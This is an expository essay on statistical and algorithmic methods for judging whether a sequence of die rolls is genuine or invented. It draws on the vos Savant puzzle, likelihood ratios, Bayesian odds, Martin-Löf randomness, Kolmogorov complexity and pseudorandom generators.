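Passing a test means only that a list is not unusual in the respect measured. With twenty rolls, 79 per cent of invented lists pass the repetition count even if the forger repeats only half as often as a die, so passing it is little reason to believe that a list is genuine.

Running more tests makes a genuine list more likely to fail one by chance. Grigoriev describes 14 measures of randomness. If an observer applied 14 independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of rejecting a genuine list, that list would fail at least one of them about 51 per cent of the time. Some measures also overlap, so failing two of them may be little stronger evidence that a list was invented than failing one. In Grigoriev's simulations of random sequences, the share of neighbouring numbers, such as 3 4, had a correlation of 0.84 with a score for counting in steps of one.

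The simplest correction, from *Bonferroni's inequality*, is to divide the limit by the number of tests. An observer who runs five tests and wants to reject at most 5 per cent of genuine lists should reject a list only if at least one test gives a p-value below 1 per cent. The 60 claimed rolls would then fail the test for evenness of counts, with a p-value of 0.8 per cent, but not the test for repetitions, with a p-value of 2.3 per cent.

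Even the first result is valid only if the observer had decided beforehand to look for counts that were too even. Someone who would also have objected to very uneven counts has two ways to reject the list and should allow only 0.5 per cent for each, in which case the list would pass. As Bochsler and colleagues explain, the correction does not protect an observer who chooses a test after noticing something odd in the numbers. That observer could look for oddities in the first half of a list and test for them only in the second half, though this leaves fewer digits to test.

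A forger who knows the tests can prepare for them. Whoever invented the 60 rolls could replace six digits with copies of their neighbours, which would raise the number of repetitions to about ten, make the counts less even and shorten some of the gaps. This might not correct the shortage of digits that recur three places later, so a forger who knew only about the repetition count might still fail the phi index.

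Someone who knows about a test may still fail it when working without aids. The volunteers in the lottery experiment tried to produce random digits and failed, and Neuringer's students needed hours of feedback. But Bochsler and colleagues warn that a skilled adversary can make up numbers that pass any given set of tests. In one case they cite, the averages of certain digits in election results matched the theoretical values almost perfectly. Kalinin and Mebane, who analysed the results, argued that the match was too good to be natural and that the fraudsters had left it as a deliberate signature.

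Observers can respond by keeping their tests secret, as Beber and Scacco suggest, or by combining tests that detect different faults. *Robust inference under Benford's law* (2025) takes the second approach with data whose genuine first digits are uneven, with 1 much more common than 9. In its simulations, combined tests could detect manipulators who knew about this pattern, with only a small loss of power. Both approaches make it harder for a forger to edit a list by hand to pass particular tests, but they help little against one who copies sixty digits from a table of random numbers.

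## How should an observer weigh the evidence for a fair die?

A significance test measures how unusual a list would be if a fair die had produced it. To judge where the list came from, the observer also needs to know how often a forger would write a similar one. A puzzle from a magazine column shows how easily people overlook this.

In July 2011 a reader asked Marilyn vos Savant, a columnist for the American magazine *Parade*, which of two results is more likely if you plan to roll a die 20 times:

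(a) 11111111111111111111

(b) 66234441536125563152

Vos Savant answered that the two lists are equally likely. But if someone rolled a die where she couldn't see it and reported that the result was one of these lists, she wrote, the answer would be (b), "because the roll has already occurred". CantorSet, a user of the website Physics Forums, quoted her answer in full and asked what others thought.

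George Alland, a maths instructor in Minnesota, wrote to *Parade* to object that the two lists remain equally likely even if nobody is watching. Vos Savant replied in October by rolling a die 20 times. She told readers that the result was either twenty 1s or 63335643331622221214, and asked whether they still thought both were equally likely. *Don't Ask Marilyn* (2011), a blog post that reprints the exchange, sides with Alland, as does Paul Nahin in the preface to a book on probability.

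### Why the mixed list is the better guess

The critics are right that hiding a roll does not change the die's chances. *Don't Ask Marilyn Part 4 or Let's Do Math* (2011), from the same blog, calculates that (b) is no more probable than (a) once someone has rolled a die 20 times. But the observer also knows that the speaker named two particular lists, and should ask why the speaker picked them.

Suppose the speaker writes down the real result, makes up a second list as a decoy, and reads out both in random order. If the die gave (b), the observer hears this pair only if the speaker chose twenty 1s as the decoy. If the die gave (a), the speaker must have happened to make up (b). The die is equally likely to give either list, so its probabilities cancel:

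odds on (b) = P(decoy is (a)) / P(decoy is (b)).

Twenty 1s is an obvious decoy that perhaps one speaker in a hundred would choose. The mixed list is one of 3.7 × 10¹⁵ possible lists, so even if people were a thousand times as likely to invent it as the average list, the odds on (b) would be tens of billions to 1.

With other procedures, the two lists are equally likely. The speaker might have fixed both lists in advance and reported a result only when one of them came up. Or the speaker might have rolled a second fair die to produce the decoy. In that case, strange as it seems, an observer who saw twenty 1s beside a jumble would have no reason to prefer the jumble.

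The timing of the roll makes no difference. If someone promises to roll a die tomorrow and show the results next to a row of twenty 1s, the observer can already expect the other row to be the real one. A participant in the Physics Forums discussion *Is Marilyn Vos Savant wrong on this probability question?* likewise concluded that vos Savant's second answer was right but her reason was wrong.

Knowing that one of the two lists is the actual result doesn't favour either one, although *Probability, Oy Vey* (2013), a blog post that defends vos Savant against Nahin, argues that it makes the mixed list more probable. A commenter on *Don't Ask Marilyn* pointed out that the answer also depends on how likely someone is to fabricate each list. Vos Savant had assumed, reasonably but without saying so, that people are much more likely to make up twenty 1s than that particular mixed list.

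### A striking result needs a likelier cause

Laplace used the same reasoning in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902) to explain why people look for a cause behind orderly results. He imagines finding letters on a table that spell CONSTANTINOPLE. Chance is no less likely to produce this order than any other, but we conclude that someone arranged the letters because a person is far more likely than chance to produce a word that people know. If no language used the word, we would not suspect a cause.

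Someone drawing 14 letters blindly from an alphabet of 26 would spell this word about once in 6 × 10¹⁹ attempts. Even if only one person in a million who laid out 14 letters would choose this word, the evidence would favour a person having arranged the letters over a blind draw by about 60 trillion to 1.

A more recent example is a Philippine lottery that drew the numbers 9, 18, 27, 36, 45 and 54, all multiples of nine, on 1 October 2022. The jackpot had 433 winners, and many people suspected fraud. Scientific American's *How math can reveal lottery fraud* describes the mathematician Terence Tao's analysis of the case. The lottery draws six numbers from 55, so every set has a probability of about 1 in 29 million, and that probability alone cannot show whether the draw was rigged.

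Corrupt officials might have chosen the numbers at random beforehand and passed them to their friends. They would have picked this set with the same probability as a fair draw, 1 in 29 million, so the result would not be evidence of corruption. If corrupt officials would have avoided suspicious-looking numbers, the result would even be evidence that the draw was honest. By the same reasoning, a list of twenty 6s is strong evidence of a trick die but not of a forger who wants to be believed.

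A faulty machine that produced only patterned sets would make the multiples of nine much more probable. But the next draw, two days later, gave 8, 10, 12, 14, 26 and 51. Scientific American sees no pattern in these numbers and concludes that they nearly rule out such a fault. Someone determined to find a pattern could point to 8, 10, 12 and 14, so the hypothesis needs a definition of "pattern" that does not depend on the results.

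According to Tao, a rival explanation has to be reasonably plausible to begin with, make the result much more probable than chance does, and fit what happens afterwards. None of the explanations he considered met all three conditions. The number of winners probably has an innocent explanation, since the six numbers lie on a diagonal of the lottery ticket and many people choose numbers that form a pattern.

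### Testing the mixed list against a forger

An observer usually has only one list and wants to know whether a die or a person produced it. The puzzle's mixed list, 66234441536125563152, is a good example because a person may have invented it.

The list has four repetitions in 19 places. The imagined dice throws that Lesaffre and colleagues collected repeated at about 8 per cent of places. If a forger repeats at that rate, and a die repeats at one place in six, the likelihood ratio for r repetitions in 19 places is

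((1/6) / 0.08)ʳ × ((5/6) / 0.92)¹⁹⁻ʳ.

Each repetition multiplies the odds on the die by 2.08, and each change of digit multiplies them by 0.906. Four repetitions in a list of twenty rolls therefore favour the die by about 4.3 to 1. Three still favour it slightly, while two slightly favour the forger. A list with no repetitions favours the forger by about 6.5 to 1, which is the strongest evidence against the die that this clue can give for a list of that length.

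These figures depend heavily on what the observer assumes about forgers. *A Comparison of Large Language Model and Human Performance on Random Number Generation Tasks* (2024) gives a repetition rate of 7.6 per cent for people who invented sequences of ten digits, for which chance would give 10 per cent. The same relative shortage with a die would mean a rate of 12.7 per cent. (The paper's main subject, ChatGPT, repeated digits only 0.1 per cent of the time. If it did the same with dice, four repetitions would almost rule it out as the source.)

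Forgers also differ from one another, so in the second row of the table the repetition rate follows a beta distribution, a standard way to describe an uncertain proportion, with the same average and spread as in the mental dice task. The table compares the puzzle's list with the one vos Savant rolled for her readers, which has seven repetitions.

| How often the forger repeats | Odds on the die with four repetitions | Odds on the die with seven repetitions |
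|---|---|---|
| At 8% of places | 4.3 to 1 | 52 to 1 |
| At a rate that varies between people | 3.1 to 1 | 3.0 to 1 |
| At 12.7% of places | 1.5 to 1 | 3.9 to 1 |
| As often as a die | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Vos Savant's seven repetitions are strong evidence that she really rolled a die only if the observer assumes that every forger is average. Allowing for forgers who repeat often removes most of that evidence. An average forger would hardly ever write seven repetitions, so if a forger did write the list, that forger probably repeats more often than average.

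### Evidence from the counts

The mixed list also contains three each of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four each of 5 and 6. These counts are as even as twenty rolls allow. *Don't Ask Marilyn* puts the probability of exactly these counts at 24 per cent, but the correct figure is

20! / (3!⁴ × 4!² × 6²⁰) = 0.09 per cent.

There are 15 ways to choose the two faces that appear four times, so a fair die gives counts this even about 1.3 per cent of the time.

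Nobody seems to have measured how often people produce counts as even as possible when they invent twenty die rolls. If they do so 10 per cent of the time, such counts favour a forger over a fair die by about 7.5 to 1. There is some reason to expect a rate well above the fair die's 1.3 per cent, since Angelike and Musch found that people used nine digits too evenly in their first 20 choices. But Loetscher and Brugger (*Exploring number space by random digit generation*, 2007) combined 16 experiments in which 488 healthy people imagined rolling dice, and found that they chose small numbers too often. People with a strong preference for small numbers will rarely produce such even counts.

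If the repetitions and the counts were independent clues, the observer could multiply the two ratios, and the result would favour a forger by 7.5 / 4.3, or about 1.7 to 1. An observer who started with even odds would then give the list a 36 per cent chance of being real. The repetitions alone would give 81 per cent and the counts alone 12 per cent, so an observer who picks just one clue to report can make a strong case for either side.

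The two clues are probably not independent. People who keep choosing overdue digits will produce even counts and few repetitions, and someone who repeats four times in twenty digits is probably not choosing overdue digits very consistently. The observer therefore needs to know how often forgers *who repeat this much* produce perfectly even counts. If 4 per cent of them do, instead of 10, the counts favour a forger by only 3 to 1, and the two clues together slightly favour the die.

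Even counts and few repetitions also tend to occur together when the die is fair. A digit can follow itself only if it appears more than once, and even counts limit how often each digit appears. Sequences of twenty fair rolls with counts as even as these average 2.4 repetitions, compared with 3.2 for all sequences of twenty fair rolls.

A model of the whole list avoids this problem because the observer doesn't have to treat the list's features as separate clues. For example, Angelike and Musch's model gives a probability for each digit, and multiplying these gives the probability of the complete list. But an observer would first have to fit the model to invented dice rolls.

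### How long a list would be enough

Twenty rolls rarely settle the matter, but the evidence accumulates as the list grows. Logarithms make it easier to see how quickly, because they turn the multiplication of likelihood ratios into addition. If the list comes from a fair die and the alternative is a forger who repeats at 8 per cent of places, each place adds on average

(1/6) ln 2.08 + (5/6) ln 0.906 = 0.040

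to the logarithm of the odds on the die. If the forger wrote the list, each place subtracts 0.032 on average. Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to a logarithm of 4.6. Repetitions alone therefore need about 115 rolls to reach 100 to 1 in favour of a genuine list, and about 145 to reach 100 to 1 against an invented one.

These are only averages. In about two-thirds of genuine lists of 116 rolls, the odds in favour of the die would be between 4 to 1 and 3,000 to 1. If the forger repeats the previous number 12.7 per cent of the time, the observer needs about 700 rolls.

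Better measures can provide more evidence from fewer digits. The median gap correctly classifies nearly 90 per cent of 20-digit lists. If a test is right nine times out of ten for both real and invented lists, its result multiplies or divides the odds that a list is invented by nine. Two matching results on separate lists by the same person would change the odds by a factor of 81 if the errors were independent. But a forger whose habits lead the test to misclassify one list will probably produce another that it misclassifies, so the second result would usually add less.

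### When a result is rare for forgers too

String 121 in Neyman's contest between forgers and judges shows how a small probability can mislead. A computer generated the string at random, but it had 94 1s and 56 0s. A fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about once in 400 sets of 150 tosses, and the judges gave the string almost no chance of being real.

Neyman thought the judges' answers were justified. A reader of his results disagreed, because people who invent sequences usually keep the two digits fairly balanced and so, like a fair coin, rarely produce such an uneven split. None of the 62 forgers in the contest had produced one. The reader guessed that between one forger in 200 and one in 50 would, which makes the split only two to eight times as likely from a forger as from a fair coin. Since half the strings in the contest were real, a judge who considered nothing else should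 have given this one an 11 to 33 per cent chance of being real.

A rough check supports the reader. Four of the 62 forgers, or 6.5 per cent, used the rarer digit between 57 and 60 times. A fair coin gives 60 or fewer of the rarer digit about 1.8 per cent of the time. By this looser standard, an uneven split is 3.6 times as likely from a forger as from a fair coin. That would give string 121 a 22 per cent chance of being real. Under the contest's scoring rule, a judge who answered 22 per cent would have lost 1.4 points, while one who answered zero lost 3.

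The judges seem to have treated a result that was rare for a coin as if forgers produced it all the time.

### What people may be judging when they judge randomness

The psychologists Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum propose that people's sense of randomness is itself a judgement about rival sources. On this view, which Griffiths and Tenenbaum set out in *From Algorithmic to Subjective Randomness*, a sequence X feels random to the extent that a random process explains it better than a regular one:

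randomness of X = log [P(X | random) / P(X | regular)].

A fair die is equally likely to produce any list of twenty rolls, so one list can feel more random than another only because a regular process is less likely to produce it. Twenty 1s feel less random than a jumble because many regular processes could produce them. Griffiths, Daniels and colleagues give the example of someone who sees eight black cars in a row and infers that a foreign dignitary is in town.

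Griffiths and Tenenbaum define regularity through a series of simple machines with different kinds of memory, which limits the regular processes a researcher can choose. Without that limit, a researcher could choose whichever processes fit the answers, and the theory could explain any judgement. A machine with very little memory can recognise an endless repetition of 1 2 1 2, but a machine needs more memory to check whether a sequence of any length reads the same backwards.

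The theory also suggests why people are so bad at spotting forged lists. If they expect a non-random process to repeat itself, as a loaded die or a stuck machine would, a list with few repetitions will seem especially random. Looking for repetition may be a sensible way to detect a faulty machine, but forgers avoid repetition, so an observer who looks for it is comparing the die with the wrong alternative.

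### Why chance is hard to confirm

Judging randomness would be difficult even for someone with perfect intuitions. Williams and Griffiths, in *Why Are People Bad at Detecting Randomness?* (2013), point out that a fair coin is a special case of a coin with an unknown bias, whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, including 0.5 or a value very close to it. Any result that is likely from a fair coin is therefore almost as likely from some slightly biased coin.

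If every possible bias is equally likely beforehand, a biased coin tossed ten times has a 1/11 probability of giving each number of heads from 0 to 10. A fair coin gives five heads with a probability of 252/1,024, so five heads favour a fair coin by 2.7 to 1. Ten heads favour a biased coin by 93 to 1. Ten tosses can therefore provide much stronger evidence for bias than for fairness.

Evidence that a coin is fair grows slowly with more tosses. A perfectly even split favours a fair coin by 8 to 1 after 100 tosses and by 80 to 1 after 10,000.

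To test whether this explains people's mistakes, Williams and Griffiths showed 120 students sequences of 40 coin tosses. One group had to decide whether each sequence came from a fair or a biased coin. A second group had to decide whether a coin with a 70 per cent chance of landing on one side favoured heads or tails. This task was easier, and the students were more accurate. A third group did the same task as the second, but with sequences chosen to provide only as much evidence as the first group had.

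The third group did no better than the first, although their task did not require them to think about randomness. In all three groups, the share of students who chose each answer closely followed the probability that a perfect reasoner would give it, with correlations of 0.92 or more. The students also took longer when the evidence was weaker.

This experiment was about the balance of heads and tails, where people's ideas are not far wrong. In a later experiment, the students had to judge whether each toss depended on the one before. The strength of the evidence still influenced their judgments, but so did the mistaken belief that random tosses alternate a lot.

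The physicist William Bialek has studied an alternative to a fair coin that is even harder to rule out, a coin whose hidden bias may change over time. Such a coin can produce streaks like those a fair coin produces by chance. In plausible versions of this problem, the probability of mistaking a random sequence of N tosses for a biased one shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/4). Halving that probability takes 16 times as many tosses, and reducing it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many. Bialek concludes that no reasonable amount of data is enough to establish with confidence that a coin is fair, and suggests that this may help explain why people misjudge random sequences.

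An observer who suspects a forger with known habits is in a much better position. The observer then expects different patterns from the forger and the die, so the odds grow exponentially with the length of the list instead of slowly.

Whether the nearly equal counts in the puzzle's list favour a fair die depends on the alternative. Twenty rolls can produce 53,130 different sets of counts, and a loaded die is equally likely to produce any of them if all combinations of chances for its six faces are equally likely beforehand. A fair die is 47 times as likely as this loaded die to produce the list's counts, so they are good evidence that the die is not heavily loaded. But if forgers produce such nearly equal counts 10 per cent of the time, the same counts favour a forger over a fair die by 7.5 to 1.

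### Choosing the rival and the starting odds

An observer can learn about forgers' habits by collecting invented lists, preferably from people in the same situation as the suspect. The students in the mental dice task had one second per throw and no reason to deceive anyone. A forger who has time to revise, or who has read about repetitions, may repeat almost as often as a die. Kleinberg and colleagues paid people to imitate a coin without being detected, and these people switched sides only slightly more often than a coin does. So if the observer suspects a careful forger, the 8 per cent rate exaggerates the value of repetitions as evidence.

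An observer can also go wrong by choosing the rival explanation after looking at the digits. The puzzle's list has no 4 in its last thirteen places, so an observer might suspect a machine that stopped producing 4s after the seventh roll. If the other five faces remained equally likely, the machine would be (6/5)¹³, or nearly 11, times as likely as a fair die to produce those thirteen digits.

But the observer would have been just as impressed if a different face had disappeared, or if the 4s had stopped at another point. With six faces and twenty places where the fault could have started, the hypothesis has 120 versions. If each is equally likely beforehand, they make the list, on average, 0.6 times as likely as a fair die does. The list is therefore weak evidence *against* a fault of this kind. In the extreme case, a machine built to print exactly this list makes it certain, but it is one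 of 3.7 × 10¹⁵ equally plausible machines, each built to print a different list.

The prior odds depend on what the observer knows about the person and on how often people in such circumstances fake their rolls, so they cannot be calculated from the digits alone. The content of the claim also matters. Laplace argued that the more extraordinary an event is, the stronger the proof it needs, because the people who report it may be lying or mistaken. A player who says that a fair die gave twenty 6s in a row is much more likely to be lying, or to have a trick die, than to have been that lucky.

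With an ordinary list, the prior odds can easily outweigh the evidence from the digits. Suppose one observer receives the puzzle's list from a friend who has nothing to gain, and starts at 19 to 1 in favour of a real die. Another receives it from a stranger who wins money if the list is believed, and starts at 10 to 1 against. Both treat the repetitions and the counts as independent, so both shift their odds towards forgery by a factor of about 1.7. The first observer still puts the chance of a real die at 92 per cent, and the second puts it at 5 per cent.

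## Why can no single sequence prove where it came from?

The two observers who ended at 92 and 5 per cent would come closer to agreement if they saw more rolls, because a longer list makes it easier to tell a fair die from a forger who repeats too rarely. More rolls would not help against a forger with no telltale habits, such as one who copies digits from a good random source.

### Copied rolls pass every test as often as real ones

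A useful test must accept most genuine lists. Because a fair die makes every possible list equally likely, the test must accept most possible lists. For twenty rolls, a test that wrongly rejects at most 5 per cent of genuine lists accepts at least 3.5 × 10¹⁵ of the 3.7 × 10¹⁵ possibilities. A test that accepted only one list in a million would leave a forger few lists to choose from, but it would also reject nearly all genuine ones.

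A forger who knows which test the observer will use can edit a sequence until it passes. Keeping the test secret prevents this, but it does not help against someone who copies old die rolls.

Suppose the forger has a notebook of rolls that somebody recorded last year, which the observer has never seen, and copies out n of them in order. Those rolls came from a fair die, so they form any particular list with probability (1/6)ⁿ. New rolls would form the same list with the same probability. The likelihood ratio is

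(1/6)ⁿ / (1/6)ⁿ = 1,

whether the list contains 20 rolls or 20 million. A test is only a calculation on the digits, so it rejects copied lists exactly as often as genuine ones. If it wrongly rejects 5 per cent of genuine lists, it catches 5 per cent of copies.

A list copied from earlier rolls of a fair die can still be called a forgery, because the person presenting it usually claims to have rolled it on this occasion. Someone who copied the digits could also have known them before placing a bet. A forger doesn't even need die rolls to copy, since a computer can turn atmospheric noise into digits from 1 to 6 with the same probabilities.

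The ratio is exactly 1 only if the forger doesn't choose the rolls for their content. Suppose he wins money for 6s, has ten old lists of twenty rolls, and hands over the one with the most 6s. His list has a 66 per cent chance of containing at least six 6s, compared with 10 per cent for a new list. He is therefore about 6.5 times as likely as an honest roller to produce a list with that many 6s.

The observer must also have no copy of the source to check the sequence against. About 600,000 of the digits in RAND's book of a million random digits could stand for faces of a die, so a list of twenty genuine rolls would match a stretch of them by chance only about once in 6 billion tries. A match would therefore be almost conclusive evidence of copying. Without a match, the observer could rule out only that book as the source.

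### A ceiling on what the digits can show

Suppose an observer starts by giving a 50 per cent chance to a fair die, 45 per cent to naive invention and 5 per cent to perfect copying. If the digits then rule out naive invention completely, the die and the copyist remain in their original proportion of 10 to 1. The probability of a fair die becomes

0.50 / (0.50 + 0.05) = 0.91.

The table shows how the observer approaches this figure by counting repetitions, if a naive forger repeats at 8 per cent of places.

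| Rolls | Likelihood ratio, die against naive invention | Probability of a fair die |
|---|---|---|
| 20, with four repetitions | 4.3 | 76% |
| About 115, in a typical genuine list | 100 | 90.2% |
| About 230, in a typical genuine list | 10,000 | 90.9% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 90.9% |

After the first 115 rolls, all further digits together add less than one percentage point to the probability that the sequence came from the die. The ceiling on that probability depends on how likely copying was before any digits were seen. If the die starts at 50 per cent, the ceiling is 98 per cent when copying starts at 1 per cent, and 71 per cent when copying starts at 20 per cent.

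A sequence can be much stronger evidence against a die than for one. If one forger in a thousand would copy the opening digits of π, skipping 0, 7, 8 and 9, the resulting list of twenty digits is 3.7 trillion times as probable from a forger as from a die. A die could still produce that list, because it produces every list of twenty equally often. An observer who initially gives the die any probability above zero, however small, will therefore never reduce it to zero. Eagle accordingly writes that a recognisable law in the outcomes counts against chance "not conclusively, but substantially".

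### Sequences that no gambler can beat

An exact definition of a random product might seem to offer a way past the ceiling, because it could replace a collection of tests with a single standard. The eye is certainly not enough. Vitányi, in *Randomness*, compares two strings of 26 binary digits:

01000110110000010100111001

10010011011000111011010000

The second sequence came from flipping a quarter. The first looks just as jumbled, but it lists the binary strings in order: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on.

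In 1919 von Mises proposed a definition of randomness based on the failure of gambling systems. He required the share of each outcome to settle to a limit, and that limit to stay the same in any endless series of places that a gambler could pick by a rule, using only earlier outcomes. The sequence 010101… meets the first condition but not the second, because someone who bets on 1 at every even-numbered place always wins. An endless list of invented die rolls would fail similarly. If only 8 per cent of the digits that follow a 4 are also 4s, a gambler can profit by betting against another 4.

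The definition must limit which rules count. For any sequence, some rule selects exactly the places where the 1s are, although no gambler could know which rule it is. If such rules counted, no sequence with a mixture of outcomes would be random. The mathematician Abraham Wald showed that random sequences exist for any collection of rules that one can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. In 1940 the logician Alonzo Church proposed allowing exactly the rules that a computer could follow.

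By then, the mathematician Jean Ville had found a more serious problem. For any numbered collection of rules, some sequences satisfy von Mises's definition even though the running count of 1s never exceeds the running count of 0s. Bienvenu and Shen (2009), in *Algorithmic information theory and martingales*, explain how to construct them.

Take a single rule, "bet after every 1". Divide the places into those the rule selects and those it skips, and write 0 and 1 alternately within each group, starting with 0. The sequence begins

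0 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0.

The selected places contain 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, so the rule gives a gambler no lasting advantage. More rules divide the places into more groups, which hides the pattern better. But every group starts with a 0 and then alternates, so the 1s never outnumber the 0s at any point in the whole sequence. With a fair coin, the chance of this is 8 per cent over 100 tosses and 0.8 per cent over 10,000, and it shrinks towards zero as the tosses continue.

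If the collection includes every rule that a computer can follow, the lead of the 0s must grow without limit. Otherwise it would keep returning to some lowest value, and a gambler could win every time by waiting for that value and betting on 0. Someone who starts with a dollar and bets ten cents on 0 at every toss will therefore never go into debt and will eventually become as rich as she likes. Von Mises's definition does not rule out her success, because the lead grows more slowly than the number of tosses and the share of bets she wins approaches one half.

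Ville's solution was to consider a larger class of betting strategies, which he called *martingales*. As *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018) explains, such a gambler may vary both the stake and the outcome she bets on. In the version that Bienvenu and Shen use, she starts with a fixed sum and can't go into debt. The game is fair, so if m(x) is her money after a series of outcomes x, then

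m(x) = [m(x0) + m(x1)] / 2,

where x0 and x1 are the same series followed by a 0 or a 1. A sequence is random in this sense if no strategy from a chosen collection makes her money grow without limit.

This idea also applies to short lists. If a gambler bets on a fair die at fair odds, her chance of ever multiplying her money by C is at most 1/C, so a large gain is evidence against a fair die. Suppose she spreads all her money over the six faces before each roll, and the winning face pays six times its stake. If she suspects a forger who repeats the previous digit 8 per cent of the time, she puts 8 per cent of her money on the previous face and 18.4 per cent on each of the others. A repetition then multiplies her money by 0.48, and a change multiplies it by 1.104. A list of twenty digits with no repetitions turns $1 into about $6.50. The factor by which her money grows is the likelihood ratio,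 here about 6.5 in favour of the forger.

Every strategy she could choose in advance leaves her, on average, with the dollar she started with, whether she bets against copied rolls or a real die.

### Passing every test that a computer can carry out

In 1966 the mathematician Per Martin-Löf proposed that a random sequence should pass every computable test. Each test can be applied at any level of strictness, such as 5 per cent, 1 per cent or one in a million, and a sequence fails only if the test rejects it at every level. For example, a sequence with a 1 at every seventh place fails because a fair coin would produce 1s at the first k of those places with a probability of only 1/2ᵏ, which falls below any level as k grows.

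The tests must be ones that a computer can carry out. Otherwise, for each sequence there would be a test that rejected only that sequence, and no sequence could pass them all. Martin-Löf showed that, with this restriction, one universal test rejects every sequence that any of the others rejects, including those that Ville constructed. Martin-Löf also showed that an endless series of fair coin tosses passes this test with probability 1.

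The definition applies only to infinite sequences. Any finite list can be the start of a sequence that passes or of one that fails. The whole sequence will almost certainly pass if rolls of a fair die follow the list, and it will fail if endless 1s follow. An observer who has seen a million rolls therefore can't tell from the definition whether they are random. Von Mises's definition has the same weakness because, as Vitányi points out, the frequencies may look stable for as long as anyone watches and still drift afterwards.

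### Lists that no short program can print

Kolmogorov's own definition does apply to finite lists. Under this definition, a list is random, or *incompressible*, if the shortest program that prints it is about as long as the list itself.

Nearly all lists are incompressible, because there are too few short programs to go round. A list of 100 die rolls contains about 258 bits of information, so there are more than 2²⁵⁸ such lists. To save 20 bits, a program can be at most 238 bits long, and there are fewer than 2²³⁹ programs of that length or less. Each program prints at most one list. The share of lists that anyone could shorten by 20 bits is therefore less than

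2²³⁹ / 2²⁵⁸ = 1/2¹⁹,

or fewer than 1 in 500,000.

Vitányi connects this count to the likelihood of different causes by comparing a fair coin with a computer that runs a randomly chosen program. If a program 20 bits shorter than the list prints it, the computer is about a million times as likely as the coin to produce that list. The observer can therefore treat a short program as evidence of a rule, just as Laplace treated the word CONSTANTINOPLE as evidence that a person had arranged the letters.

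The definition helps little with twenty rolls, which contain only 52 bits. A program that calculates π is longer than that, so twenty digits from π would probably count as incompressible. Eagle notes that on this definition all short sequences are random, including those not produced by chance. The result also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which a single symbol prints whichever list they chose. The choice of language matters much less for long lists, because a translator of fixed length can convert programs from one language to another.

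Requiring a long list to be incompressible would exclude many forgeries, including digits of π and the output of Marsaglia's method, which short programs can generate. It would also exclude lists by a naive forger who repeats the previous roll only 8 per cent of the time, because a program can use that habit to save about 0.047 bits per roll, or 47 bits over 1,000 rolls.

Aaronson goes further in *The Quest for Randomness*, writing that, under reasonable assumptions, these ideas can in principle "certify" that someone really produced a string randomly. They could show that no short program printed the list by itself, so something just as hard to describe must have contributed to it. But that something could be a notebook of old die rolls. A person who copies 1,000 rolls from the notebook is as likely to hand over an incompressible list as one who rolls a die 1,000 times, so even a perfect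 proof that the list is incompressible would leave the likelihood ratio between copying and rolling at 1.

### Why nobody can confirm that a long list is incompressible

Aaronson also points out a practical obstacle: no program can compute the complexity of every list. Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Computational Complexity*, recalls meeting a version of this problem in a programming course at Columbia University in the early 1960s, where the students competed to write the shortest program for each exercise. When nobody could improve on the best program, they knew this didn't prove it was the shortest, and they never found a way to begin such a proof.

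Anyone who finds a short program that prints a list has proved that the list is compressible. To prove that it isn't, they would have to show that no program shorter than the list prints it. Some programs run for a very long time before printing anything, others run forever, and no method can always tell the two apart. An observer who keeps running programs may find shorter and shorter descriptions of a list, but has no general way to know whether they have found the shortest.

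A short argument shows that no cleverer method exists. Suppose a program could calculate the complexity of any list. Someone could then write a second program that goes through all lists in order and prints the first one with a complexity above a billion bits. It would be short, because it needs only the first program, some instructions for searching and the number one billion, which takes 30 bits to write. Yet it would print a list that no program of a billion bits or fewer can print, so the first program cannot exist.

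The contradiction resembles Berry's paradox about "the smallest positive integer that cannot be defined" in fewer than a billion characters, a phrase that seems to define the number in far fewer. But computer programs don't have the vagueness of English definitions, so here the contradiction proves that the first program can't exist.

Chaitin applied the same reasoning to mathematical proof. A formal system, such as the standard axioms of set theory, has exact rules for what counts as a proof, so a computer can generate all its proofs one after another. A program could search these for the first proof that some particular list has a complexity greater than n, then print that list. If the search routine takes c bits, the whole program takes about

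c + log₂ n

bits. For large n, this is far less than n, so the program would print a list that the system had just proved to be beyond the reach of such a short program. If the system proves only true statements, the search can never succeed. Every such system therefore has a fixed bound, above which it can't prove the complexity of any list at all.

Stronger axioms can raise the bound, but Chaitin showed that n bits of axioms can't prove that a sequence's complexity is more than a fixed amount above n. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, roughly estimates the bound for ordinary arithmetic or set theory at no more than 100,000 bits, equivalent to about 39,000 die rolls. The complexity of a million coin tosses will almost certainly exceed this bound, but nobody will be able to prove that it does within those systems. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses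 5,000 bits for set theory, though only as an illustration.

The theorem may not rule out a proof for a list of 100 rolls. But to show that nobody can shorten the list by 20 bits, a mathematician might have to eliminate almost 9 × 10⁷¹ programs.

A person who knows that a sequence came from fair coin tosses can be practically certain that it is nearly incompressible, without examining it. In *Are Random Axioms Useful?* (2011), Shen points out that the probability of fair tosses producing a sequence that can be compressed by more than 1,000 bits is less than 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Someone who has only the sequence can't even confirm that it is incompressible, let alone that a die produced it.

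### Long lists from a short seed

A forger who has no notebook can use a *pseudorandom generator*, a fixed rule that stretches a short random *seed* into a much longer sequence. A seed of 128 coin tosses can produce millions of die rolls. The list is highly compressible, because anyone with the seed and the rule can reproduce it, but the forger relies on the seed being hard to find. There are 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible seeds, so an observer who knew the rule and tried a trillion seeds a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. But if the forger uses a birth date as the seed, the observer has to try only about 36,500 dates per century.

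With only twenty rolls, even unlimited computing power would not help an observer. A good generator has about 10²³ seeds for every possible list of that length, so it could have produced almost any list, including a genuine one. With 1,000 rolls, there are about 10⁷⁷⁸ possible lists, and a genuine one would almost never match any seed, so an observer who could search every seed would be able to identify a forgery by finding a match.

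Cryptographers consider a generator secure if no efficient program can distinguish its output from truly random digits noticeably better than by guessing. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Nobody can try every efficient program, but the computer scientist Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that one kind of test is enough. In the *next-bit test*, a program is given the first part of the output and has to predict the next bit. If no efficient program can predict it correctly noticeably more than half the time, the generator passes every other efficient test too.

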